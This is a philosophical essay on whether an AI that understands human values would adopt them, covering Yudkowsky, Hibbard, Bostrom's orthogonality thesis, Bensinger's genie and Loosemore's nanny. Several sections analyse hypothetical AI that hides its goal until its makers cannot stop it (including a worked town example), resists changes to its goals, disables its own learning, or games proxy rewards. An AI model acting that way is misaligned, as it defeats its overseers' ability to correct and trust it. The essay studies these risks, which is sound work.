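Yudkowsky thought a machine's bias was especially unlikely to match ours for the concepts people care about most. In *Unnatural Categories*, he defined an unnatural category as one whose boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it.

"Poison" is a natural category in this sense. Hemlock and cyanide look nothing alike, but anyone can find out whether a substance is poisonous by seeing what it does to people. People call a poison fatal if it destroys most of the brain and leaves the body breathing in a hospital bed, but merely dangerous if it destroys one kidney. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that they care much more about their brains. His explanation isn't quite fair, because losing a brain also changes far more of what a person will do, so someone interested only in prediction would separate the two poisons as well.

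His other example is harder to explain away. Yudkowsky imagined training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought over whether to keep her alive. No ancient Greek went on breathing for years with so much of the brain gone, so the people who labelled the pictures would never have had to decide whether breathing or thinking matters more. Their labels therefore contain no answer. A machine that also read Greek philosophy would have more to go on, but Americans who knew the medical facts still disagreed about Schiavo, so there was no single human verdict for a machine to match.

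Even an ordinary concept can lose its natural boundary when it becomes a goal. People decide whether an odd object is a paperclip by trying to hold paper together with it. Someone who wanted the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, for their own sake, would have no such test. He would have to decide whether molecule-sized paperclips count, and he might not have considered the question before a machine started making them.

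Yudkowsky thinks that asking what "true happiness" is amounts to asking which kind of happiness is most valuable. People who think that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre wouldn't make them truly happy usually believe this because they don't want to live like that. He explained Hibbard's confidence about smiles in a similar way. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. But Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley face because he is thinking about what he wants his machine to produce.

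One reader of *Magical Categories* found the smiley faces extremely implausible and suggested a better example, in which the machine puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone profoundly content. Most people would hate the idea, but Hibbard's recogniser would correctly classify the drugged people as content. Their faces, voices and body language would all be those of contented people, a brain scan might well confirm it, and they would say they were happy if the machine asked. If ordinary contentment is a natural latent, the drugged kind may well belong to it too, in which case the boundary most people want would divide a single natural category.

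### The reply to Legg

Legg argued that high intelligence requires reliable deep abstractions, but this doesn't determine where the boundary of happiness should go. Yudkowsky replied that a given thing can be classified under more than one deep abstraction. An apple, for example, is a red object, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell. A machine may understand all of this and still not know what someone pointing at an apple wants more of.

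Yudkowsky also doubted that a machine would form some of the relevant concepts at all. To predict people, it has to model what makes them say yes, including cocaine, bribes and arguments with flaws they haven't noticed. If its only goal is to get a yes, it doesn't need to model what people would say if they knew all the facts. Yudkowsky compared this to predicting Bob, who believes that a locked safe contains a diamond. The prediction has to take Bob's belief into account, but whether the diamond is there makes no difference as long as he can't open the safe.

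Legg answered that people reveal their values all the time, in soap operas, political debates, and a friend's phone call about a break-up. Without understanding these values, nobody could explain much of what people do. He had learned that hemlock is poisonous from the story of Socrates, without ever seeing the plant, and he expected a superintelligence to learn about human ethics the same way.

Legg has the stronger argument about happiness in this exchange. People talk a great deal about false happiness, so a machine that predicts what they say must also predict that most of them would refuse the drug today and that many would defend it once they had taken it. It would know both facts, but it could not work out from them whether to listen to people before they take the drug or after. Yudkowsky allowed that going from a model of people's moral views to an idealised version of those views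 might be only a short step, and that programmers could perhaps supply it, but he insisted that a machine built only to predict and manipulate people would have no reason to take that step by itself.

### Asking people

In Hibbard's 2004 revision, people keep telling the machine whether its judgements of happiness are right. This feedback does not supply the boundary, because the machine then has to classify expressions of agreement, which is why Yudkowsky introduced his molecular loudspeakers.

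*Unnatural Categories* considers a rule for the paperclip machine that amounts to "ask me, and see if I say yes". Its hint to the reader is to look at the words "ask", "me" and "say yes", each of which is another concept with its own boundary. A perfect copy of the programmer might count as "me", and so might the programmer after a glass of the drugged water.

Continued learning also helps only as long as people can correct the machine. In another email to Hibbard that June, Yudkowsky wrote that by the time the machine could make molecular smiley faces, their vast number would outweigh its makers' frantic frowns. His argument assumes that the machine goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step. If its abilities grew slowly, its makers might see the first thousand smiley faces and mark them as mistakes. But a reader of *Magical Categories* noted that a machine that cared about the number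 of smiles might hide this goal until nobody could stop it.

### Whether the count predicts anything

Four concepts fit the six labels in the small example, but a learner need not give them equal weight. Solomonoff induction, for instance, halves a concept's weight for every extra bit of description. Suppose "smile-shaped and alive" has the shortest description, adding "and not microscopic" or "or microscopic" takes three more bits, and adding "but not both" to the "or microscopic" version takes another three. The shortest concept then gets 79% of the weight. The learner gives the molecular smiley face only an 11% chance of being a smile and the cluster of living cells an 89% chance. A strong bias like this makes the learner's choice predictable, but the choice can still be wrong.

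The alignment researcher Alex Turner, in a later comment on *Magical Categories*, called such counting arguments wrong or at least irrelevant, and thought Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive biases. In the post, Yudkowsky also ridiculed the idea of getting a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, but programmers have since built networks that play good chess by training them on records of games.

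Another reader brought up the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work on learning quantum states. The space of possibilities in that problem is also doubly exponential, yet a learner can predict the results of new measurements to a fixed accuracy after making far fewer measurements than one might expect. But his result applies only to new measurements from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't help a machine whose circumstances have changed.

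Yudkowsky wrote that learning from labelled examples is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. He and his critics therefore agree that we can't use the number of possible concepts to predict which one a real learner will form. They disagree about whether real learners' biases are close enough to ours, and only experiments can settle that.

In one small experiment, Turner put the smiley-face case to a language model and reported that it answered correctly. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that we should expect a model trained to please human raters to give the answer they like. The test is also weak because the case was probably not new to the model. Language models learn from text on the internet, where people have been arguing about molecular smiley faces for two decades.

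### Faces and extremes

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) offers better evidence that biases can match. Yudkowsky had claimed that human value is so fragile that a machine missing a single part of it, such as the dislike of boredom, might replay one perfect moment for ever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, yet image models that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated portraits that she hadn't selected for quality, and wrote that almost none of the faces from that source had anything obviously wrong with them, although she had once seen a neon green one.

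Grace compared leaving boredom out of a list of human values written from memory to a child leaving the nose out of a face drawn from memory. She thought a machine that learns from many examples should make much smaller errors. She also argued that small errors may not matter much, because there is no single set of human values. People differ from one another, and even one person might reach different conclusions by thinking things over at different times. A machine's values could be slightly wrong and still be no further from a given person's values than other people's are.

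But these portraits are typical faces. The image model produces something like an average sample of what it has learned, whereas a machine that maximises happiness looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose a recogniser is wrong about one design in a million. Someone who checks a thousand random designs will almost certainly find no errors, but a machine that searches a trillion will find about a million. If any of those wrongly scored designs scores higher than a genuinely happy person, the machine will choose the highest-scoring one.

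Some of Grace's defenders replied that image models pass even this test. Many of these models turn a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face. But the most probable input need not produce the picture that a judge of faces would score highest, and a maximiser would look for the highest-scoring one.

Faces are also easier to check than happiness. Almost anyone can see at once when a model has drawn a face badly, so mistakes in the training data are rare and easy to correct. Whether people would be happy under a plan for the next thousand years is something nobody can judge as reliably.

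### Rival theories of well-being

Even with perfect recognition, the engineers would have to decide whose idea of happiness to use. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, into three groups. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. Desire theorists think well-being is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Simple versions of these theories imply different judgments about unusual lives.

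| Case | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is content because of the drug, which she would have refused | good | bad | bad |
| A man wants only to count blades of grass, and enjoys doing it | good | good | bad |
| A composer is miserable for years but writes the great symphony she wanted to write | bad | good | good |

The theories mostly agree about ordinary lives, because people who have friends and succeed at what they care about tend to enjoy themselves. Examples of such lives would therefore do little to show a machine which theory its makers meant, just as the photographs in the story did not show whether to detect tanks or clouds. The theories disagree about the kinds of lives that a powerful machine could create in large numbers.

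Philosophers have not settled the matter by thinking about such lives either. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, and critics of hedonism take this to show that something besides experience matters. Hedonists can answer that people refuse because they are attached to the lives they know, and that some would also refuse to unplug if they learned they had been in the machine all along.

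One could object that these are theories of well-being, and that "happy" only describes a state of mind. In that case the people who drink the drugged water really are happy, and a machine that classifies them as happy is correct. This makes the boundary easier to learn, but it creates a problem for Hibbard's proposal. He wanted machines to make people happy out of love for them, and someone who loved those people might well keep the drug out of their water.

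Hibbard relied on people agreeing almost unanimously about what counts as a human. There is no such agreement about the drug, the grass-counter and the composer. A superintelligence could understand all three theories better than any philosopher and predict who would accept each one. But if it asked its makers which theory they had meant by "happiness", they might well give different answers.

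## The case that understanding a goal does not supply it

Even if the makers agreed on one theory of happiness and the machine learned exactly what they meant by the word, it could still have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a machine that recognises human smiles without error and then fixes them onto people's faces. Learning more about happiness would not make it stop, because it was never trying to make anyone happy.

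Yudkowsky made the same point to Legg in the comments on *Magical Categories*. If a superintelligence never confuses smiling faces with happy people, as Legg held, then one rewarded for smiles will keep pursuing smiles. A machine that did confuse them might do less harm. If its concept of a smile were mixed up with good company and good news, it would produce some of those along with the smiles, whereas a machine that can tell them apart can leave them out.

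Adding more rules about smiles may not help. In *The Value Learning Problem*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares (2015) considered a series of fixes to Hibbard's 2001 machine. At first the machine builds cheap animatronics, mechanical figures that imitate happy people well enough to set off the recogniser. If its makers insist on real humans, it drugs them. If they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each rule blocks one way of getting a high count of happy expressions, and the machine switches to the nearest alternative.

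Soares explained this with three quantities: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, the things that look happy have been people about two metres tall who matter a great deal. Hibbard's goal specifies only the number, so the machine has no reason to preserve the usual size or moral importance, and it can make far more happy-looking things if they are tiny and feel nothing.

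### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. He held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, his term for a terminal goal. For example, a brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom's argument required only that such a man could be excellent at arranging his life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays. Defining intelligence this way makes the thesis easier to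 defend, but the thesis then doesn't cover any richer kind of wisdom.

The idea goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the stove is on will get up to turn it off only if she also wants something, such as to prevent a fire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about happiness without being moved to promote it.

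Bostrom welcomed this support but did not want his thesis to depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He thought the thesis could also be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational mind, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them.

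Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but began by conceding that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent whose main wish is to be less intelligent, he pointed out, will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. With those exceptions, he argued, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He made a weaker claim about agents that people could actually build, which was that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little.

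His most useful argument concerns an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. Engineers could connect an oracle to a machine of ordinary intelligence with any goal they liked. The machine would query the oracle about the consequences of each option, then pick the one that best served its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that nobody could build an oracle. One weakness is that the ordinary machine has to generate the options and may miss the best one, although it could presumably query the oracle for suggestions.

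Armstrong also considered the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with much the same goals. He quoted an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The makers of these machines would often try to prevent their goals from converging. A burglar who built a machine to help him steal would do his best to stop it from developing a conscience, and if the idea is right, he must fail even if he foresees the danger.

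### Possible minds and likely minds

These arguments show which minds could exist, not which ones anyone will build. When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, he wrote that the paper would succeed if it made people who expect a smart AI to find the right morality argue for that view instead of assuming it. For AI designers, he thought the thesis was mainly a warning that they would have to work on an AI's goals as well as its intelligence. Bostrom noted in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals may be logically possible without being easy to build.

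*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the orthogonality thesis as the claim that few combinations of intelligence and motivation are impossible, then relying on the claim that the two are almost unrelated in practice. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, similarly worries that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then apply one that is useful but implausible. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, traces the problem to the words "could in principle", because an agent may exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing of intelligence and goal even though some pairings are far more natural and likely than others.

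A description of a workable design would be enough to show that a superintelligence could pursue smiles instead of happiness. Hutter's AIXI comes close to providing one because it pursues whatever reward it receives, although nobody can build it. Showing that such a machine is likely requires knowing how engineers will train their machines and which goals that training tends to produce. The number of possible goals doesn't tell us which are likely. A pack of cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 different orders, but new packs nearly always come in the same one because of how the factory packs them.

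In *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form claims only that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. If people could work out how to make paperclips when paid enough, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake should find it no harder.

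The strong form could turn out to be false. A self-improving machine has to make sure that its successors share its goal. Arbital accepts that if this were especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life, it would contradict the intuitive claim behind the thesis, but nobody has shown that it is. Even the strong form concerns how well a paperclip-maker would work, not how often training produces one. Another presentation of the *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that the possible designs also include nice machines, and that we can't tell from the thesis which designs a human researcher would want to build.

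Bostrom went a little further in his conclusion, writing that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal out in full, since pi takes one line of code and welfare might take far more. It is much less obvious for a machine that learns from people.

The case for worrying about the machine that loves pi is based on the size of the space of possible minds. There is a better reason to worry about the smile-seeker, because in the 2001 design its makers reward it for expressions of happiness, and a machine that ends up pursuing those expressions has learned what they rewarded. That outcome still isn't certain, since training might instead produce a machine that wants the happiness behind the expressions.

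### Three actions

A small calculation shows how the same knowledge can lead to different choices. Two machines look after a town of 1,000 people. Each can help the people, drug them, or leave them alone and manufacture pictures of smiles. Both machines predict the results for one day exactly:

| Action | Smiling faces, pictures included | Happy people |
|---|---|---|
| Help people | 600 | 800 |
| Drug them | 1,000 | 0 |
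| Make pictures of smiles | 50,000 | 500 |

The zero reflects the view that drugged contentment is not happiness. Hedonists would write 1,000 there instead.

For each action a, s(a) is the number of smiling faces that result, and h(a) is the number of happy people. The world model supplies both numbers, and the machine picks the action with the highest utility, U. It makes pictures if U = s and helps people if U = h. The table is the same in both cases, so the two machines would get the same score on a test of what they know about happiness. If the town bans pictures, the machine with U = s chooses its next best action, the drug, which the machine with U = h ranks last.

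Now both machines learn more, and each gets better at what it was already doing. Better chemistry raises the number of smiles that a day's work on the pictures can produce from 50,000 to 50 million, and the smile-seeker makes the pictures. Better medicine raises the number of people that help can make happy from 800 to 950, and the happiness-seeker uses the medicine to help them.

Better knowledge of people can also hide the difference between the two machines. Suppose the makers would notice the original pictures on the first day, destroy them that night and switch the machine off. A smile-seeker that does not foresee this gets only 50,000 smiles. One that does might help people for 100 days, which yields 60,000 smiles, until its makers trust it so much that they can no longer stop it. If it then makes pictures for 900 days, it ends up with about 45 million smiles. For the first 100 days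 it behaves just like the machine that wants people to be happy. Bostrom warned that an agent may promote human welfare for as long as that serves its goal, but that when the situation changes its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

A goal that is partly right can fail in a similar way. Let U = s + 1,000h, so that one happy person counts for as much as 1,000 smiles. With the original pictures, helping scores 800,600 and making pictures scores 550,000, so the machine helps. With the pictures that are easier to make, making them scores 50.5 million, so the machine switches. Its makers might have tested it for years before then and seen nothing wrong. This result depends on each extra smile counting as much as the last. If further smiles soon stopped adding to the score, the machine would keep helping.

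In a real but much simpler case, new options changed the outcome while the goal stayed fixed. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares wrote that it would have produced an ordinary oscillator on a simulated board with only the features people thought relevant. The program had no world model and understood nothing, so this is evidence about searching for high scores, and only indirectly about minds.

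### The genie that knows

In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk and later joined MIRI, answered the natural suggestion that a machine's makers tell it to do what they really mean. On this view, the machine will eventually understand them better than they understand themselves, so they could let it work out the details.

Bensinger imagined asking a superintelligent genie to fulfill his values and getting a heap of ashes. The genie may have understood the wish perfectly and not cared what he meant by it. This would explain the disaster even though a superintelligence is, by definition, smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help him, and nobody made this one hate him.

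Programmers also have to write the genie's first version, which Bensinger called the seed, a fairly simple program that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. They choose its goal at the start, when neither they nor the seed fully understand human values. The superintelligence will understand those values, but by then it will already have a goal. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence which goal to choose, because it won't exist until after they have chosen one.

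The makers might try to avoid this problem by telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to know what they are. But they would have to code that instruction too, along with a test for which values are better. If the test is slightly wrong, the superintelligence will carefully give itself the wrong values. It will know that the test was a mistake and that its makers would regret it, but it will act on that knowledge only if it already cares about what they would regret.

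Bensinger doubted that programming a machine to understand what people mean would be easier than giving it good values. There may be no single method for working out what a person means from their brain, and a program may need to understand a good deal about human values before it can interpret human speech at all. Even if a machine knows exactly what "be friendly" means, there is plenty of room for error in what it does with that knowledge.

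He also gave reasons for expecting intelligence to arrive first. Many more people were working on it, and it helps with nearly every goal. It is also easier to improve step by step, because a machine's prediction errors soon become apparent when events turn out differently. There is no such check on values, since a machine with bad ones may still achieve all its goals. This last point seems to me the strongest, and it doesn't depend on seeds or on machines that rewrite themselves.

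The argument about timing is weaker because it assumes that a machine's goal is fixed before the machine understands much. A machine that understood people early might still be open to correction. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected to the whole account, arguing that a machine this incoherent would not be intelligent.

If the goal comes first, the machine has a reason to protect it. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it will usually resist changes to them. This is a problem for Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which the recogniser keeps learning from people. Soares described a machine that values animatronics highly and knows that further training would make it value them less. Since that would lead to fewer animatronics, the machine may remove the part of itself that learns.

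Bostrom listed exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. People who don't much like children sometimes decide to have one, expecting to love the child once it arrives. In each case, an existing desire or trait of the agent leads to the change.

### Contraception

MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses people as an example of minds that understand a purpose without adopting it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to reproduction, but people who learn this keep their desires and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

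Some people do oppose contraception because they think sex is for having children, but they usually attribute this purpose to God. They already care what God intends, so a belief about his intentions can change what they do. Few people care what natural selection "intended", a word Soares and Fallenstein put in quotation marks to acknowledge that natural selection did not literally intend anything.

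*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite lesson from human history. It argues that people have known about contraception for thousands of years and are still on course to become the most successful species ever. That is a fair reply to the claim that evolution failed completely at getting humans to reproduce. But the agenda's point was about what people want, and a population can grow while hardly anyone in it is trying to spread their genes.

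The analogy is also limited because it rests on a single case. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says he keeps returning to evolution because it is the only example of such a process producing a general intelligence. One example is enough to show that a mind can understand the process that shaped it without being motivated by that understanding, but not how often this happens, especially when engineers can inspect the results and change the training, which evolution could not do.

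### Titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares published a new version of the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). By then engineers were training AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing out their goals. The book describes such systems as grown rather than crafted, and keeps the claim that a machine can know what people value without valuing it.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the book's online supplement, describes a machine that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone suggests that it rebuild itself to pursue happiness. The machine accurately predicts that it would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it declines.

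The supplement then reverses the case, with an alien offering you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to be cured, because a cure would mean fewer cubes. You can predict this and still have no reason to take the pill. The authors don't expect the first superintelligence to be a cube-maker. They use the cube-maker as a simple example of a mind that works differently from a human one. Since they stipulate its goal, the example can show that knowing about happiness would not change that goal, but it can't show that training would produce anything similar.

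They rely on a different argument for that. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, allows for the sake of argument that a machine might pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". The machine might then grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They call the right kind of caring a narrow target, and they think humane behaviour during training is fairly weak evidence of what a machine would do with far more power.

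The list shows that "caring about people" can mean many things, but a learner may be much more likely to learn one of those meanings than the others. Counting the concepts that fit a set of labels has the same weakness. The supplement accepts that engineers who understood intelligence well enough could in principle build a machine that knows what people mean and wants to do it, but expresses doubt that anyone can do this with present methods.

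### Goals that nobody wrote

The main objection to this line of argument is that it treats the goal as a separate part. In the calculation about the town, U is on its own line, and anyone can replace s with h. Bensinger's programmers likewise write a goal into the seed, and the understanding comes later. Modern systems do not obviously have such a part. Engineers start with a neural network of more or less random numbers and adjust them all in training. The same adjustments may shape both what the network knows about happiness and what it tends to do about it, and no one can open a file and find the goal.

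In 2013 Armstrong wrote that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of a machine that maximises a utility function written by its programmers, because they could substitute another. The thesis is harder to establish for agents that are not built this way, among which he named neural networks and humans. For these cases he suggested combining two systems in one machine. The first measures progress towards a goal and punishes or erases the second if it falls short. The second therefore works hard for a goal it didn't start with, much as an employee works for wages. This helps to show that such a machine is possible, but engineers who build it have deliberately made the goal a separate component again.

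A better reply is that a machine that learns its goal can also learn a proxy for what was intended. Soares and Fallenstein described a training set that labels many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of needless suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that look happy are good. A machine that learns this rule may build animatronics, although nobody wrote down that goal. It could know that animatronics feel nothing, just as the smile-seeker in the town knew how many people were happy.

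They suggested that the machine should notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. Soares thought that even this might go wrong. The machine could spend its first two weeks asking whether the wind and the height of the ground matter, and ask whether the happy-looking things need brains only after its programmers had lost interest. A machine with a good model of people would know that they care far more about the brains than about the wind. Its makers would still have to build it so that this knowledge changed what it pursued.

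## The case that understanding constrains what a mind pursues

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that no capable machine could keep its knowledge of people from affecting how it treats them. The nanny of the title is a superintelligence whose makers tell it to make people happy. It concludes that the surest method is to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward, and does so despite people's protests.

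Loosemore took the dopamine drip from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. In a version by Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, the machine rewires people's brains to make them happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

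His complaint differs from Hibbard's, which was about a machine that mistakes smiley faces for people. The nanny understands the protests but doesn't treat them as evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.

### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore blamed the nanny's behavior on a style of design he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and combines them into statements, each with a degree of truth. Its goals are also statements. A planner breaks each goal into smaller ones, and a utility function scores the results. If the goal statement defines happiness as a high level of dopamine, the planner uses everything else the machine knows about happiness only as information for reaching that goal.

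Loosemore's alternative was a swarm relaxation intelligence, made of a large number of simple elements, many of them meaningless on their own. The elements are linked by weak constraints, each of which favours some combinations of states over others. They keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy the constraints as well as they can, and no single constraint has to be met. People seem to read bad handwriting this way. If a word could be "cat" or "cut" and the sentence is about chasing mice, the reader sees "cat" without having to deduce it. He expected the machine's motives to work the same way, so its goal of making people happy would depend on much of what it knew about happiness.

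Suppose such a swarm is choosing between the drip and ordinary help. The drip satisfies one constraint, with a weight of 10, that people's brains should show the chemistry of pleasure. Help satisfies three others: people agree to the plan (5), they go on seeing their friends (4), and they can do the things they care about (4). Help scores 13 and the drip scores 10, so the swarm chooses help. A logical machine whose goal includes only the chemistry scores the drip at 10 and help at 0, so it chooses the drip. But the swarm would choose the drip too if the weight on chemistry were 15, so its choice depends heavily on where the weights come from.

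Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with anything like human abilities, but that about seven billion human beings were already swarm relaxation intelligences. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI must behave like a logical machine. Today's neural networks are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, although most of them don't satisfy constraints in the way he described. But humans are weak evidence that the design is safe, since some have tortured and killed people who were begging them to stop.

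### The doctrine of logical infallibility

According to Loosemore, the nanny scenario depends on a hidden assumption he called the doctrine of logical infallibility. Under this doctrine, the machine acts on any conclusion its reasoning engine reaches, even one with a probability attached, and no evidence that the reasoning went wrong can make it stop. He thought a superintelligence would know that its abstract symbols have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it had to cut its searches short for lack of time. A superintelligence that followed the doctrine would therefore know it was fallible but act as if it were not.

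He imagined the programmers explaining to the nanny that its engine can make mistakes, that a design error setting it against their intentions is a perfect example, and that the drip is therefore a mistake. The story works only if the nanny answers that it doesn't care.

Loosemore also thought that such a machine would fail at other tasks. He later gave the example of a robot gardener picking strawberries. Its planner is certain that it should use a flamethrower, although the robot knows this will burn the strawberries to charcoal and can hear the cooks shouting. A machine that trusted its planner over such evidence would make similar mistakes when it tried to cook eggs or outwit the people coming to switch it off. Loosemore asked why the problem should appear with human happiness but not with a million other goals.

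He argued that his opponents had to explain how one machine could be both wildly incoherent about happiness and brilliant at everything else. He denied claiming that a machine too dumb to understand an order to be friendly would be too dumb to be dangerous.

The paper ends by predicting that a logical AI that noticed the contradiction in its design would remove it by rebuilding itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence, so that it could take in as much context as possible. It would also protect the part of its code that checks its plans against what its makers intended.

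### Whose mistake is it?

The programmers' protests show that they did not want the drip. Loosemore concludes that the machine's reasoning has gone wrong, but this doesn't follow if the machine was reasoning about how to raise dopamine, because the drip does raise it. The mistake is in the goal the programmers wrote, and the machine can know all about its own fallibility and still have no reason to doubt the plan.

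Suppose a driver sets her satnav to find the shortest route, and it sends her over a mountain track. She complains that she wanted to arrive quickly, which is good evidence that she chose the wrong setting but no evidence that the satnav measured the roads wrongly. If the track were longer than the main road, the satnav would have failed at the task she set it.

The gardener that burnt the strawberries failed at its own goal, which was to deliver strawberries, because it delivered charcoal. This suggests an answer to Loosemore's question about the million other goals. A machine whose goal is dopamine in people's brains has a reason to correct any error that would reduce that dopamine, including nearly every error about eggs, electricity and the police. But disappointing its makers doesn't set back its goal, as long as they can't stop it.

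Some designs do make Loosemore's step valid:

| What the machine pursues | What it learns from the protests | Does it give up the drip? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score for dopamine | Its makers regret the score they wrote | Only if they might stop it |
| Happiness, as its world model represents it | People on the drip may not be happy | Yes, if the model counts them as unhappy |
| Whatever its makers meant | It has probably misunderstood them | Yes |
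| A balance of many weak constraints | The plan conflicts with constraints about consent | Yes, if those constraints weigh enough |

A machine that pursues whatever its makers meant treats their instructions as evidence of what that was. Suppose it starts out 70% sure that they meant dopamine and 30% sure that they meant a richer idea of happiness. Protests like these are a hundred times more likely if they meant the richer idea. After hearing them, the machine is about 98% sure of the richer idea and takes everyone off the drip. A machine with a fixed score for dopamine can do the same calculation and reach the same 98%, but the result doesn't affect what it does.

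The prediction about redesign has the same weakness. A machine that maximises dopamine has a reason to improve how it handles evidence, because better reasoning will produce more dopamine. It has a reason not to add a constraint about consent, because that would produce less. Bostrom's argument that agents tend to protect their goals therefore applies, and the machine would improve its reasoning without becoming kinder.

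### Acting on the mismatch

The makers could add a separate check that compares the machine's goal with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea but warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

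He is right if every plan must pass the check, including a plan to rewire the programmers. Yudkowsky's worry applies if the check adds points to a total, because the machine can then look for the easiest way to earn them. Even a check that every plan must pass depends on definitions, because the machine might describe its plan misleadingly or not count a small change to the programmers' diet as a plan.

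Critics of the paper argued more generally that a machine may detect a mismatch between its goal and its world model, but nothing will change unless some part of the machine acts on the mismatch in favour of the world model. One critic cited George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, who used a computer to find a weight-loss diet. It returned 500 gallons of vinegar. The answer was ideal for the problem as Dantzig had written it down, but he had stated the problem badly. The program isn't quite the kind of machine Loosemore was talking about, because it had no general knowledge to contradict its answer.

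Loosemore answered that a constraint system needs no extra part, because it compares its goal with its knowledge everywhere and all the time. It would never settle on a plan that conflicts with so much of that knowledge. For the system to choose the drip, he argued, thousands of constraints would have to fail at once and independently of one another.

If a system has 1,000 constraints, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that more than half are wrong is practically zero. But the errors may not be independent. If the system's makers taught it all 1,000 constraints by rewarding it for happy faces, that one mistake could have skewed them all in the same direction.

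The critics were mostly thinking of a machine with a separate goal, while Loosemore was thinking of a machine without one. He gave a good reason to build a machine with no separate goal, but a much weaker reason to believe that every superintelligence would become such a machine.

### Two notions of intelligence

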